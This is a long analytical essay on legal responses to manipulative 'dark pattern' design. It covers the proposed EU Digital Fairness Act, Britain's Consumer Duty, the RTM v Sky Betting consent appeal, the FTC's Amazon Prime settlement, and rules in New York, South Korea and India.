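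Despite its name, the Digital Fairness Act would apply in physical shops as well as online. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" would be a more accurate title. They also point out that Article 3(3) would count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A trading app could then distort a consumer's decision by keeping her scrolling, even if she bought nothing.

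Article 10 is the main rule on interfaces. It would forbid traders to design or run them "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the wording is close to that of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including shops that sell only their own stock. Article 10 also refers to economic behaviour, whereas the Digital Services Act refers to free and informed decisions.

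A new part of the blacklist would ban certain dark patterns without requiring proof of their effect. In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report on the proposal, Dolejš counts ten of them among 62 blacklisted practices. They include presenting refusal as the wrong choice and making a highlighted option look like the only one. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) adds fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to get people to reverse a decision.

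The Commission could add digital practices to this list through delegated acts, rules it makes under powers the legislature gives it. Under the 2005 directive, only the legislature can change the list. The new power would let the Commission keep up with designers who replace a banned trick with a similar one. But the EU treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature, and companies may argue that a new outright ban is one of them. Sibony and colleagues want the power to cover the whole blacklist, since traders also invent new tricks offline.

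### Whether the new bans duplicate old ones

Some of what the proposal targets is already illegal. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that when the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, presented the proposal, her example of a dark pattern was a shop falsely claiming that only five items were left. The 2005 directive already treats a false statement about a product's availability as misleading if it is likely to affect a purchase. Before the proposal appeared, the law firm Goodwin (2025) noted that sceptics feared it would duplicate existing rules instead of improving enforcement.

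Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but replies that this has not stopped it from spreading. Kitson (2026), in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, reports the Commission's figure that more than 80 per cent of popular shopping sites and apps use manipulative tactics. If that is roughly right, existing law has not deterred many firms. An outright ban is easier to enforce than a test that requires an authority to work out how an average consumer would react to each design.

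The duplication argument is stronger against the general rule in Article 10, which would overlap with the law on misleading practices, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Domínguez de Olazábal also wants the Commission to clarify how these laws fit together. In May 2026 the DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had already called for the two main regimes to work as a coherent whole, so companies that would prefer fewer rules are not the only ones raising this complaint.

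### Vulnerability as a circumstance

The 2005 directive gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the proposal would refer instead to disability, age, credulity, or a "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, not only because they belong to a category such as the elderly.

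The new wording is hard to satisfy, however. Few courts would call being tired at eleven at night a grave circumstance, for example. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anybody responds to a sales message. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament, similarly says that most people can be deceived online. Before the proposal appeared, BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asked the EU in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to include this in the definition of the average consumer.

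That would protect more people without requiring anyone to prove a personal misfortune. But if the law assumed that everyone was always easily misled, it might prohibit ordinary reminders that most customers handle well. *Compass Banca* takes a middle course by allowing an authority to show that a particular design would mislead even a careful person.

Article 5(3) also depends on impaired judgement. Elena's misfortune is serious, but she judged her options well. The wording better fits a borrower who is too panicked to compare two loans than one who compares them calmly and finds both bad.

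### Targeted advertising and individual prices

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. It would also ban such advertising when the profile uses the sensitive data that EU data protection law lists separately, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. Spending records are not normally on that list, so a shop could still use them to advertise headphones to an adult on payday.

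In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban, on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12 does not include this ban, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. According to Stroebele Romero, a Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a lawful business model. That explains why the Commission did not ban all personalised advertising, but not why it dropped a ban limited to advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. A better defence of the omission is that an authority could still use the general rules against misleading and aggressive practices. But it would have to prove its case under those rules each time, which is the difficulty that specific bans are supposed to remove.

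Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. For everyone else, personalised prices would stay legal. Traders must already tell online customers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price.

The certainty requirement leaves a large gap. Suppose a shop's software identifies 1,000 customers who each have a 60 per cent chance of being in serious financial trouble, and the shop charges all of them more. It can expect about 600 to be in trouble, but it doesn't know with reasonable certainty that any particular customer is. The shop could avoid knowing even this much by training its software only to predict what people will pay.

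The requirement exists because a shop that had to identify every vulnerable customer would need to collect more information about debts, illness and family problems. Both articles state that traders do not have to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. The Commission could have avoided this trade-off by restricting certain uses of data for all customers, but that would also have ended some discounts that people like.

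### Software that buys for the consumer

Articles 26 and 27 would set the first EU rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. Dolejš explains that the definition covers software able to decide and act with legal effect without human intervention, whether or not it counts as AI under the AI Act. The definition could therefore cover a simple program that follows fixed purchasing rules, even if the user approves every purchase.

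On first use, the consumer would have to choose how much freedom to give the agent:

- She confirms every contract it proposes.
- She confirms only certain contracts, for instance those above a price limit.
- She confirms nothing, and the agent buys on its own.

She could change this setting at any time. Before asking for her approval, the agent would have to give her basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

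These settings let her decide in advance how much of the choice to make herself, but the agent could still favour a sponsor's product within her limits.

The proposal also includes a duty to provide information, which should stop shopping agents from becoming "double agents". Dolejš takes the phrase from the debate around the work of Christoph Busch, a lawyer at the University of Osnabrück whose research the Commission used. The duty's effect will depend on how people use the information. In the bookshop experiment, a "Sponsored" label did little to reduce the effect of a chatbot's sales talk. A buyer who lets her agent make purchases without asking her to confirm them may not read any disclosure until the parcel arrives.

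### Fines and the estimated savings

The Commission cannot directly enforce these consumer rules today; it mainly coordinates national authorities. A companion proposal would let it investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, which is also a legal reason for replacing the directive.

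For coordinated cross-border cases, member states must allow fines of at least 4 per cent of a company's turnover in the countries concerned. If a company had a worldwide turnover of 10 billion euros, including 500 million in those countries, national law would have to allow a fine of at least 20 million euros, while the Commission could impose up to 600 million. A company earning a few million a year from a dark pattern might risk a fine of 20 million but not one of 600 million.

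Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the two proposals together could save consumers up to 13.7 billion euros a year. That is about 30 euros for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the estimate includes the value of lost time, such as an hour spent trying to cancel a subscription.

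Kitson cites another Commission figure, that manipulative and other unfair practices cost consumers 10.3 billion euros a year. A law cannot prevent more harm than exists, so the two figures must count different things. Neither measures how many purchases people would disown on reflection. The total includes a buyer who paid 40 euros too much for headphones she had wanted for months, but it might leave out one who paid a fair price for headphones she had resolved not to buy.

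### What the rules mean for credit and investing

Unfair-practice law already applies to banks, lenders and investing apps. The proposal would keep an exception that lets member states impose stricter rules on financial firms than on other traders, because financial products are complex and mistakes can be costly. A country could in principle restrict prize draws in trading apps even if the rest of the EU allowed them. But lenders and brokers would still face different rules in different countries, which the change to a regulation would otherwise reduce.

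For financial contracts made at a distance, Article 16e of the Consumer Rights Directive has, since June 2026, banned interface designs that deceive or manipulate consumers or impair their ability to decide freely. It also requires each country to act against at least one of three practices: giving some choices undue prominence, repeating a request after the consumer has answered, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The Commission plans to remove Article 16e and rely on Article 10, months after firms had to start complying with it.

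The change would probably matter less to customers than it sounds, because Article 10 covers deception and manipulation in similar terms and its blacklist would apply in every country. But Article 16e gives regulators a rule written for finance, and its reference to free decisions would cover more than economic behaviour if a court gave weight to the difference in wording.

The rules on instalment credit have changed more. The old EU rules excluded most interest-free credit, so much buy now, pay later lending fell outside them. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers interest-free loans from third-party lenders. It also covers the four monthly instalments in the headphones example if the shop itself provides the credit, because its exemption for shops applies only to credit repaid within 50 days, or 14 days for large online sellers.

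The lender must now assess whether the shopper can repay, and must tell her if it used automated processing of her data to personalise the offer. It may not treat a preselected option as her agreement to a loan. Advertisements for credit must warn that borrowing costs money.

These rules work well for the default plan but less well for the cases of Paul and Elena. With 5,000 dollars in savings, Paul would easily pass a check on his ability to repay, even though he had decided not to borrow. Elena might fail the check and lose the only loan available to her.

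| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Unfair practices by any trader, including lenders | In force; the Digital Fairness Act would replace it |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Manipulative interfaces on online platforms | In force, with exceptions for practices under older laws |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative or exploitative AI likely to cause significant harm | In force |
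| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 16e | Manipulative interfaces for financial contracts made at a distance | In force; the Commission plans to remove it |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Consumer loans, including most buy now, pay later | Has applied since 20 November |
| Digital Fairness Act | Unfair practices online and offline | Proposal before the Parliament and the Council |

The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, may still change the proposal. As drafted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls this a short time to redesign so many websites and apps.

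### An off switch for addictive features

The criticism that the proposal leaves too much to users is mostly about Article 17, which covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and streaks. It could apply to an investing app that rewards customers for trading every day. Adults would be able to turn such features off, but the features could be on by default.

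The Commission considered having addictive design features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in. That figure covers only respondents who already wanted action, so it does not show what most consumers think.

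Virkkunen defended the choice by saying many adults like these features, such as streaks that help them exercise or learn a language. She said the off switch would have to be "very visible". Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens in the Parliament, predicts another "stupid cookie banner", with people clicking through settings whenever they open an app.

Virkkunen's argument shows why a complete ban would be a mistake, but if features were only off by default, someone who wants a language streak could still turn it on in a few seconds. The screen-time experiments suggest that many people would use an off switch, but a company that earns money from compulsive use has an incentive to make the switch tedious. If features were off by default, the company would have to persuade people that they are worth having.

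Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that a firm might defend a manipulative feature by saying that users were free to disable it, and wants the text to rule out that defense.

### The headphones purchase under Article 10

If the Parliament and the Council adopted the proposal unchanged, the four versions of the headphones purchase would probably come out as follows.

| Version | Rules already in force | Article 10 |
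|---|---|---|
| False warning | Illegal | Illegal under the blacklist |
| True warning | Usually legal | Probably legal if the shop presents it fairly |
| Default plan | Illegal if the lender infers agreement from the preselected option | Possibly illegal as well |
| Payday message | Probably legal | Unclear |

The blacklist would make the false warning illegal regardless of who sees it. An authority would not need to show that the warning changed anyone's decision, so the shop would be liable for showing it to the shopper who had been saving since the spring, even if that shopper would have bought anyway.

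Whether a true low-stock warning would be banned depends on the final wording. Dolejš describes the blacklisted practice as creating an impression of scarcity, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, refers to false low-stock claims. A low-stock label can be true and still mislead, for example if a large delivery is due the next day. But a ban on every impression of scarcity would go too far, because shops could not tell customers when something really is running out.

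If a shop lists the 240-euro pair first in its search results because the manufacturer paid for that position, it must disclose the payment there. If the shop lists that pair first because its own margin is higher, it has no such payment to disclose. An authority would then have to argue that the ranking itself is likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their choices, which is difficult while the cheaper pair is visible further down.

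The payday message is true, uses no sensitive data and leaves the shopper free to ignore it. Whether it manipulates her depends on what counts as manipulation. Philosophers dispute this, and courts would have to decide it when applying Article 10. The alternative to proving manipulation is to show that the timing is likely to materially distort her behaviour. Suppose that, according to the shop's records, 3 per cent of customers buy after a payday message, compared with 2 per cent after a message on a random day. If the shop chose the days at random, about a third of the payday purchases depended on the timing.

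That would establish that the message changed customers' decisions, but not that it impaired their ability to decide, since they may have waited until they could afford the headphones. Return rates could help settle this, but the authority does not have the shop's records. The DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, has proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that traders would have to show that their designs do not exploit consumers' vulnerability. The shop would then have to show whether customers returned the headphones they bought on payday.

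## Duties and enforcement in Britain, the United States and other countries

British financial firms already have a duty roughly like that of a shop required to prove that its payday messages did not exploit anyone. Such a shop would have to find out what happened to the customers who bought. US authorities rely more on acting against deceptive firms one at a time. New York also requires businesses to tell customers when software has used their personal data to set a price.

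### Britain's Consumer Duty

Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has required British financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Under guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a firm acts in bad faith if, for example, it exploits people's emotions or behavioural biases to mislead them or to create demand for a product. The FCA can therefore object to a message that contains nothing false, and it does not have to prove that a particular customer would otherwise have decided differently.

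The FCA says trading apps must design and test their services so that customers can make timely and properly informed decisions. The FCA's *Gaming trading* also links this duty to "sludge", meaning excessive obstacles that stop people acting in their own interest. An app could breach the duty by hurrying customers into a trade or by making it tedious to withdraw money.

So far, the FCA has mostly given trading apps warnings and guidance. In 2022 it told them to review their game-like features, then ran its experiment on notifications and prize draws. In 2025 it published a review of 12 trading-app firms. Sikder (2025), in *FCA's Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws*, reports that the firms accepted the need for responsible design but did not check whether customers understood what they were doing. This is a serious gap because a firm cannot know whether it is meeting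 a duty to improve its customers' results if it does not check them.

In a December 2025 discussion paper, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned that apps could breach the Consumer Duty by encouraging people to buy cryptocurrencies or contracts for difference, which are usually leveraged bets on price movements, according to BrokersView's *FCA Issues Warning on Trading Apps Pushing CFDs and Crypto*. By July 2026 the FCA was investigating 11 possible breaches, according to Investment Week's *'Gloves are off' as FCA investigates 11 potential breaches of Consumer Duty* (2026). Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

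There is little evidence yet that the duty has improved customers' results. Professional Adviser's *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review* (2026) reports that the FCA found firms taking "encouraging steps" for vulnerable clients, with more still to do, but this finding concerns firms' conduct and does not show whether clients fared better. FCA research also found significantly worse returns among people whose apps had many engagement features, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Keen traders' preference for such apps may partly explain the difference, and the research does not measure the duty's effect.

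The effect is hard to isolate because the duty began for nearly all firms at once, leaving no similar British firms for comparison. Researchers could instead compare British customers with customers of the same app in a country without such a duty. According to the FCA, about 1.6 million British adults used a trading app in 2024, and nearly half of them were under 35. In its experiment, that age group ended up with riskier portfolios.

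### Instalment credit under the new British rules

Britain began regulating most buy now, pay later credit on 15 July 2026. Lenders need FCA authorisation, and lending without it is a criminal offence, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The rules in the FCA's *PS26/1* (2026) cover interest-free credit repaid within 12 months in no more than 12 instalments. A&O Shearman's *Buy now, pay later* reports that the market grew from 60 million pounds in 2017 to more than 13 billion in 2024.

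Lenders must check whether a borrower can afford the credit, and they are also subject to the Consumer Duty. A lender would find it hard to defend a preselected instalment plan if it knew from its own records that the plan left many customers with debts they struggled to repay. The British rules do not cover credit that a shop provides itself, although the new EU directive often does. The four payments for the headphones would fall under the British rules if an outside lender financed them, but not if the shop itself let the customer pay in instalments.

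The regime is less than five months old, so it is too early to know whether it has reduced missed payments. Lenders will also have turned some people away, and a fair assessment would have to include what those people did instead.

### A gambler who clicked "accept"

An English lawsuit came unusually close to addressing whether a customer's choice was authentic. The claimant, anonymised as RTM, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company built a profile of him and sent him targeted marketing. He argued that this was unlawful and led him to gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have.

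Lord Justice Warby (2026) sets out the facts in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*. When RTM activated his account in April 2017, he clicked "accept and close" on a notice about cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. He received no direct marketing until July, when the company recorded a change in his preferences that he could not remember making. The company later revised its process for new data protection rules. Its records showed that in April 2018 he scrolled through its terms and privacy notice, ticked four boxes, and left his marketing preferences unchanged. RTM said he had not read the notice and would have ticked the boxes to make it go away.

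The company relied on his consent. The High Court ruled in January 2025 that he had not validly given it. As UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) explains, Mrs Justice Collins Rice distinguished three strands in the idea of consent:

- What the person actually thought about, understood and wanted.
- Whether the person made an autonomous choice about consenting.
- Whether the firm could produce good enough evidence of consent.

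A customer who chooses not to read a clear privacy notice gives poorly informed consent, but that choice can still be autonomous. The judge did not think RTM had made such a choice. She found that he clicked through the consent screens because of an uncontrolled craving to gamble, and that he saw them only as an obstacle.

The judge also accepted that RTM wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it, but wanting it was not enough. Frankfurt's unwilling addict similarly wants the drug but takes it against his will. The judge asked whether RTM's decision was free enough, which she said might be "a fine balance", but she did not require Frankfurt's second-order volition.

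She thought the company's 2018 process made it probable that customers in general would choose autonomously. But she held that a firm could not rely on that general probability when there was evidence that a particular customer had not chosen autonomously.

### The appeal judges' objective test

The Court of Appeal overturned this ruling in April 2026. Its official summary, the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), states that a firm does not have to prove what was in a customer's mind, and that a customer's impaired ability to make autonomous decisions is irrelevant to consent. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

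1. Data protection law defines consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes, so consent is something a person does.
2. The indication must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and these requirements concern how the firm dealt with the customer.
3. If consent also depended on the customer's state of mind, no firm could ever be sure of having it, however good its process.
4. Legislators are unlikely to have intended a rule that firms could not be sure of obeying.
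5. Consent therefore does not depend on the customer's state of mind.

The first step is hard to dispute. The court drew on an EU ruling about an online lottery, which held that leaving a preselected box ticked is not consent because the customer has done nothing. The second step is weaker where it concerns "freely given". In guidelines the judgment quotes, European regulators say that consent is not free if there is an "inability to exercise free will", which could easily describe compulsion inside a customer's own mind. Warby accepts that some of the guidance is consistent with a subjective element, but thinks the guidance as a whole supports an objective test.

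The third step shows the drawback of the High Court's approach, under which a firm could also break the law by relying on a click from someone whom a blackmailer was threatening in the next room. But the fourth step does not necessarily follow, since the law sometimes holds firms liable for risks they cannot eliminate. For example, a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous kettle even if it took great care. The court answers that data protection law has to balance privacy against the freedom to run a business, and that protecting problem gamblers more fully is a job for the legislature.

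Warby also objected that the High Court had treated consent as a matter of degree without identifying the scale or the threshold. Philosophers such as Killmister can conclude that a desire is partly someone's own, but a court has to decide whether the company must pay.

The table shows how both tests apply to four simplified cases in which the privacy notice is clear and the customer can refuse marketing without losing the service.

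| What the customer did | High Court, 2025 | Court of Appeal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Left a preselected box ticked | No consent | No consent |
| Ticked a box after freely deciding not to read the notice | Consent | Consent |
| Ticked a box because of a compulsion the firm did not know about | No consent, if the compulsion was serious enough | Consent |
| Ticked a box after telling the firm that a compulsion affected his choices | No consent, if the compulsion was serious enough | Possibly no consent, because the click might be ambiguous |

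Sky Betting and the UK's data protection regulator had proposed a compromise in which a customer's addiction could matter if the firm knew or ought to have known about it. The court rejected this too, because it would require a judge to examine the minds of both parties, and firms might have to prove that a customer was not impaired. But the proposal deals with much of the unfairness to firms, and some firms are well placed to notice a problem. Sky Betting built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, the same kind of record that might show someone chasing losses.

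The court also suggested that using someone's data might be unfair, and therefore unlawful, if the firm knew or should have known that something had overborne that person's will. RTM's unfairness claims remain undecided, and the court held that his case must go back to the High Court.

RTM has appealed to the UK Supreme Court. The court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists whether consent is purely objective among the issues he raised, and records that he was granted partial permission to appeal on 28 September. For now, the Court of Appeal's test is the law in England.

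Claims based on what a firm should have known may also be getting harder to make. Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, reports on a November judgment about Luke Ashton, a Betfair customer who took his own life. The legal expert in the article says the judgment narrows the circumstances in which a court can hold that an operator knew about a customer's gambling disorder.

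The objective test is useful to firms designing a checkout because they can find out in advance whether their notice is clear and their boxes are separate. But it is almost no help in judging whether a choice is authentic, because a person can give valid consent while acting on a desire he is struggling to resist.

Consent rules have had mixed effects. New data protection law led Sky Betting to redesign its consent process in 2018, and the High Court judge called the result a distinct improvement, but the claimant, RTM, clicked through the new process as readily as the old one. Swansea University's *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of UK-licensed gambling websites were still breaking data protection law.

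### Amazon Prime and the right to cancel easily

The FTC can show that a screen is deceptive without examining a customer's state of mind. Its largest recent case concerned Amazon Prime, a subscription for free delivery and other services. The FTC alleged that Amazon hid important details about price and automatic renewal, and labelled the button for refusing the subscription "No, I don't want Free Shipping", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

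Cancelling was also difficult. Fortune (2025) reports that the FTC described a cancellation process with four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, which Amazon staff called "Iliad". While the sign-up screen worked partly by misdirecting attention, the cancellation process could deter even customers who understood everything and knew what they wanted.

Amazon settled in September 2025 for 2.5 billion dollars without admitting guilt. It agreed to pay a civil penalty of 1 billion dollars and refund 1.5 billion to about 35 million customers, up to 51 dollars each, according to Fortune (2025). The average refund is about 43 dollars, roughly the price of three months of Prime at 14.99 dollars a month.

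The settlement had to separate customers who wanted Prime from those who had not meant to join or stay. It gave automatic refunds to people who had signed up through the disputed screens and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. Low use is a sensible but imperfect sign that somebody did not want a subscription, and it is easier to check than whether they regret having one. Someone may join deliberately and forget to use the service, or join by accident and then order every week because delivery is free.

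The case's effect on Amazon's designs is hard to establish. The court order requires Amazon to simplify cancellation, according to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*. Amazon told AppleInsider that it had already made the required changes, many of them years earlier. The FTC's investigation may have prompted some of those changes, since it began long before the settlement. The total payment was about 0.4 per cent of Amazon's 2024 sales of 638 billion dollars. A fine at the proposed EU maximum of 6 per cent would have been about 38 billion dollars.

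In 2024 the FTC also adopted a general rule, known as "click to cancel", that would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, six days before its main provisions were due to take effect. According to Dickinson Wright's *Rule Interrupted* (2025), the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires when a rule will cost the economy more than $100 million a year.

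The ruling brought back a rule from 1973, which Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* says covers only "prenotification plans". In such a plan, a book club might announce next month's title and send it to every member who does not refuse in time. The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026 by asking for public comments by 13 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) notes that the agency still brings cases under older laws and that roughly 30 states have their own rules.

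Case-by-case enforcement lets the FTC focus on serious abuses and act against new tricks that no list of banned practices mentions. But it is slow. The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 over designs that were already several years old, and customers did not get their refunds until after the 2025 settlement.

### Robinhood and the abandoned rule on predictive software

In December 2020, Massachusetts's securities regulator accused Robinhood of using game-like features to encourage inexperienced customers to trade frequently. The state had recently required brokers to act in their customers' best interests when giving advice, and the complaint did not depend on showing that Robinhood had lied to customers. This makes the case closer to Britain's Consumer Duty than to the FTC's case against Amazon.

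Robinhood challenged the rule and won at first, but the state's highest court upheld it in 2023. In January 2024 the company agreed to pay 7.5 million dollars to settle this case and another about a data breach. It also agreed to restrict features such as celebratory images tied to frequent trading. Robinhood had already removed the best-known of these, the digital confetti that fell after some trades, in 2021. Like Amazon, Robinhood changed its design while under legal pressure but well before the case ended, so it is hard to say how much the settlement added.

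The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a much broader rule in July 2023, covering software that brokers and investment advisers use to predict or guide investors' behaviour. If the software put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate that conflict or neutralise its effect, rather than just disclose it.

Under the proposal, a broker that earned money on each trade and trained its notifications to increase trading would have had to change them so that they no longer put its revenue ahead of its customers' interests. A message warning customers about the tax on a sale would have been much easier to defend.

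One argument for the proposal was that investors cannot usefully consent to a conflict of interest in software that treats each of them differently and keeps changing. The weak effect of labels in the bookshop experiment supports this argument. Another was that existing federal rules for brokers apply mainly to recommendations, and a notification that a share has fallen by 5 per cent may not count as one.

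Critics, including two of the SEC's five commissioners, replied that the proposed rule defined the software so broadly that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. They also argued that existing duties and disclosure dealt with most conflicts, and that firms might withdraw useful tools instead of testing every one. The objection about breadth is the strongest. It justified narrowing the definition, perhaps to software trained to increase trading or revenue, but the SEC withdrew the whole proposal in June 2025. Since the rule never took effect, there is no evidence of how it would have affected trading or returns.

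### Notices about personalised prices

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act allows most personalised prices but requires a notice beside them: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, arguing that the compulsory wording violated shops' freedom of speech. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in October 2025, and the law took effect the following month. The state can seek up to 1,000 dollars for each violation.

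The notice corrects the belief that everyone gets the same offer. But shoppers cannot learn from it whether they are paying more or less than others, or which data the software used. A customer with a 40-euro discount could see the same words as one whose price the software had raised by 40 euros.

Such a law might work even if few shoppers read the notices. A shop that finds the wording embarrassing could stop personalising its prices. That would help customers who would have paid more and hurt those who would have received discounts. Researchers could measure this by repeating the Instacart test in New York and in states without such a law, though the newer laws in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey leave fewer states to compare.

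### South Korea and India

South Korea has banned six kinds of dark pattern in online shopping since February 2025, including preselected extras and unnecessary obstacles to cancelling. Companies must also get a customer's consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription. The consent rule deals with inertia more directly than a refund does, because a customer who has forgotten about the trial pays nothing.

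India's consumer authority listed 13 prohibited dark patterns in 2023, including false urgency and subscription traps. In June 2025 it told online platforms to check their own designs within three months, and 26 companies later declared that they complied. An independent inspection would be much better evidence of compliance than these declarations.

The Reserve Bank of India's May 2025 rules apply more directly to borrowing. An app that compares loans from several lenders must show the available offers that match the borrower's request, with their annual cost and monthly repayments. It may not use dark patterns to push one lender's loan. These rules would help Elena if a cheaper lender would accept her but the app steered her to lenders that paid it commission.

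The Reserve Bank also requires a cooling-off period of at least one day on digital loans. A borrower who changes his mind during that time can repay the money and a proportionate share of the cost without penalty, although the lender may keep a reasonable processing fee if it disclosed one in advance. Paul, who borrowed at midnight after resolving not to, could cancel the next morning without proving that anyone had manipulated him.
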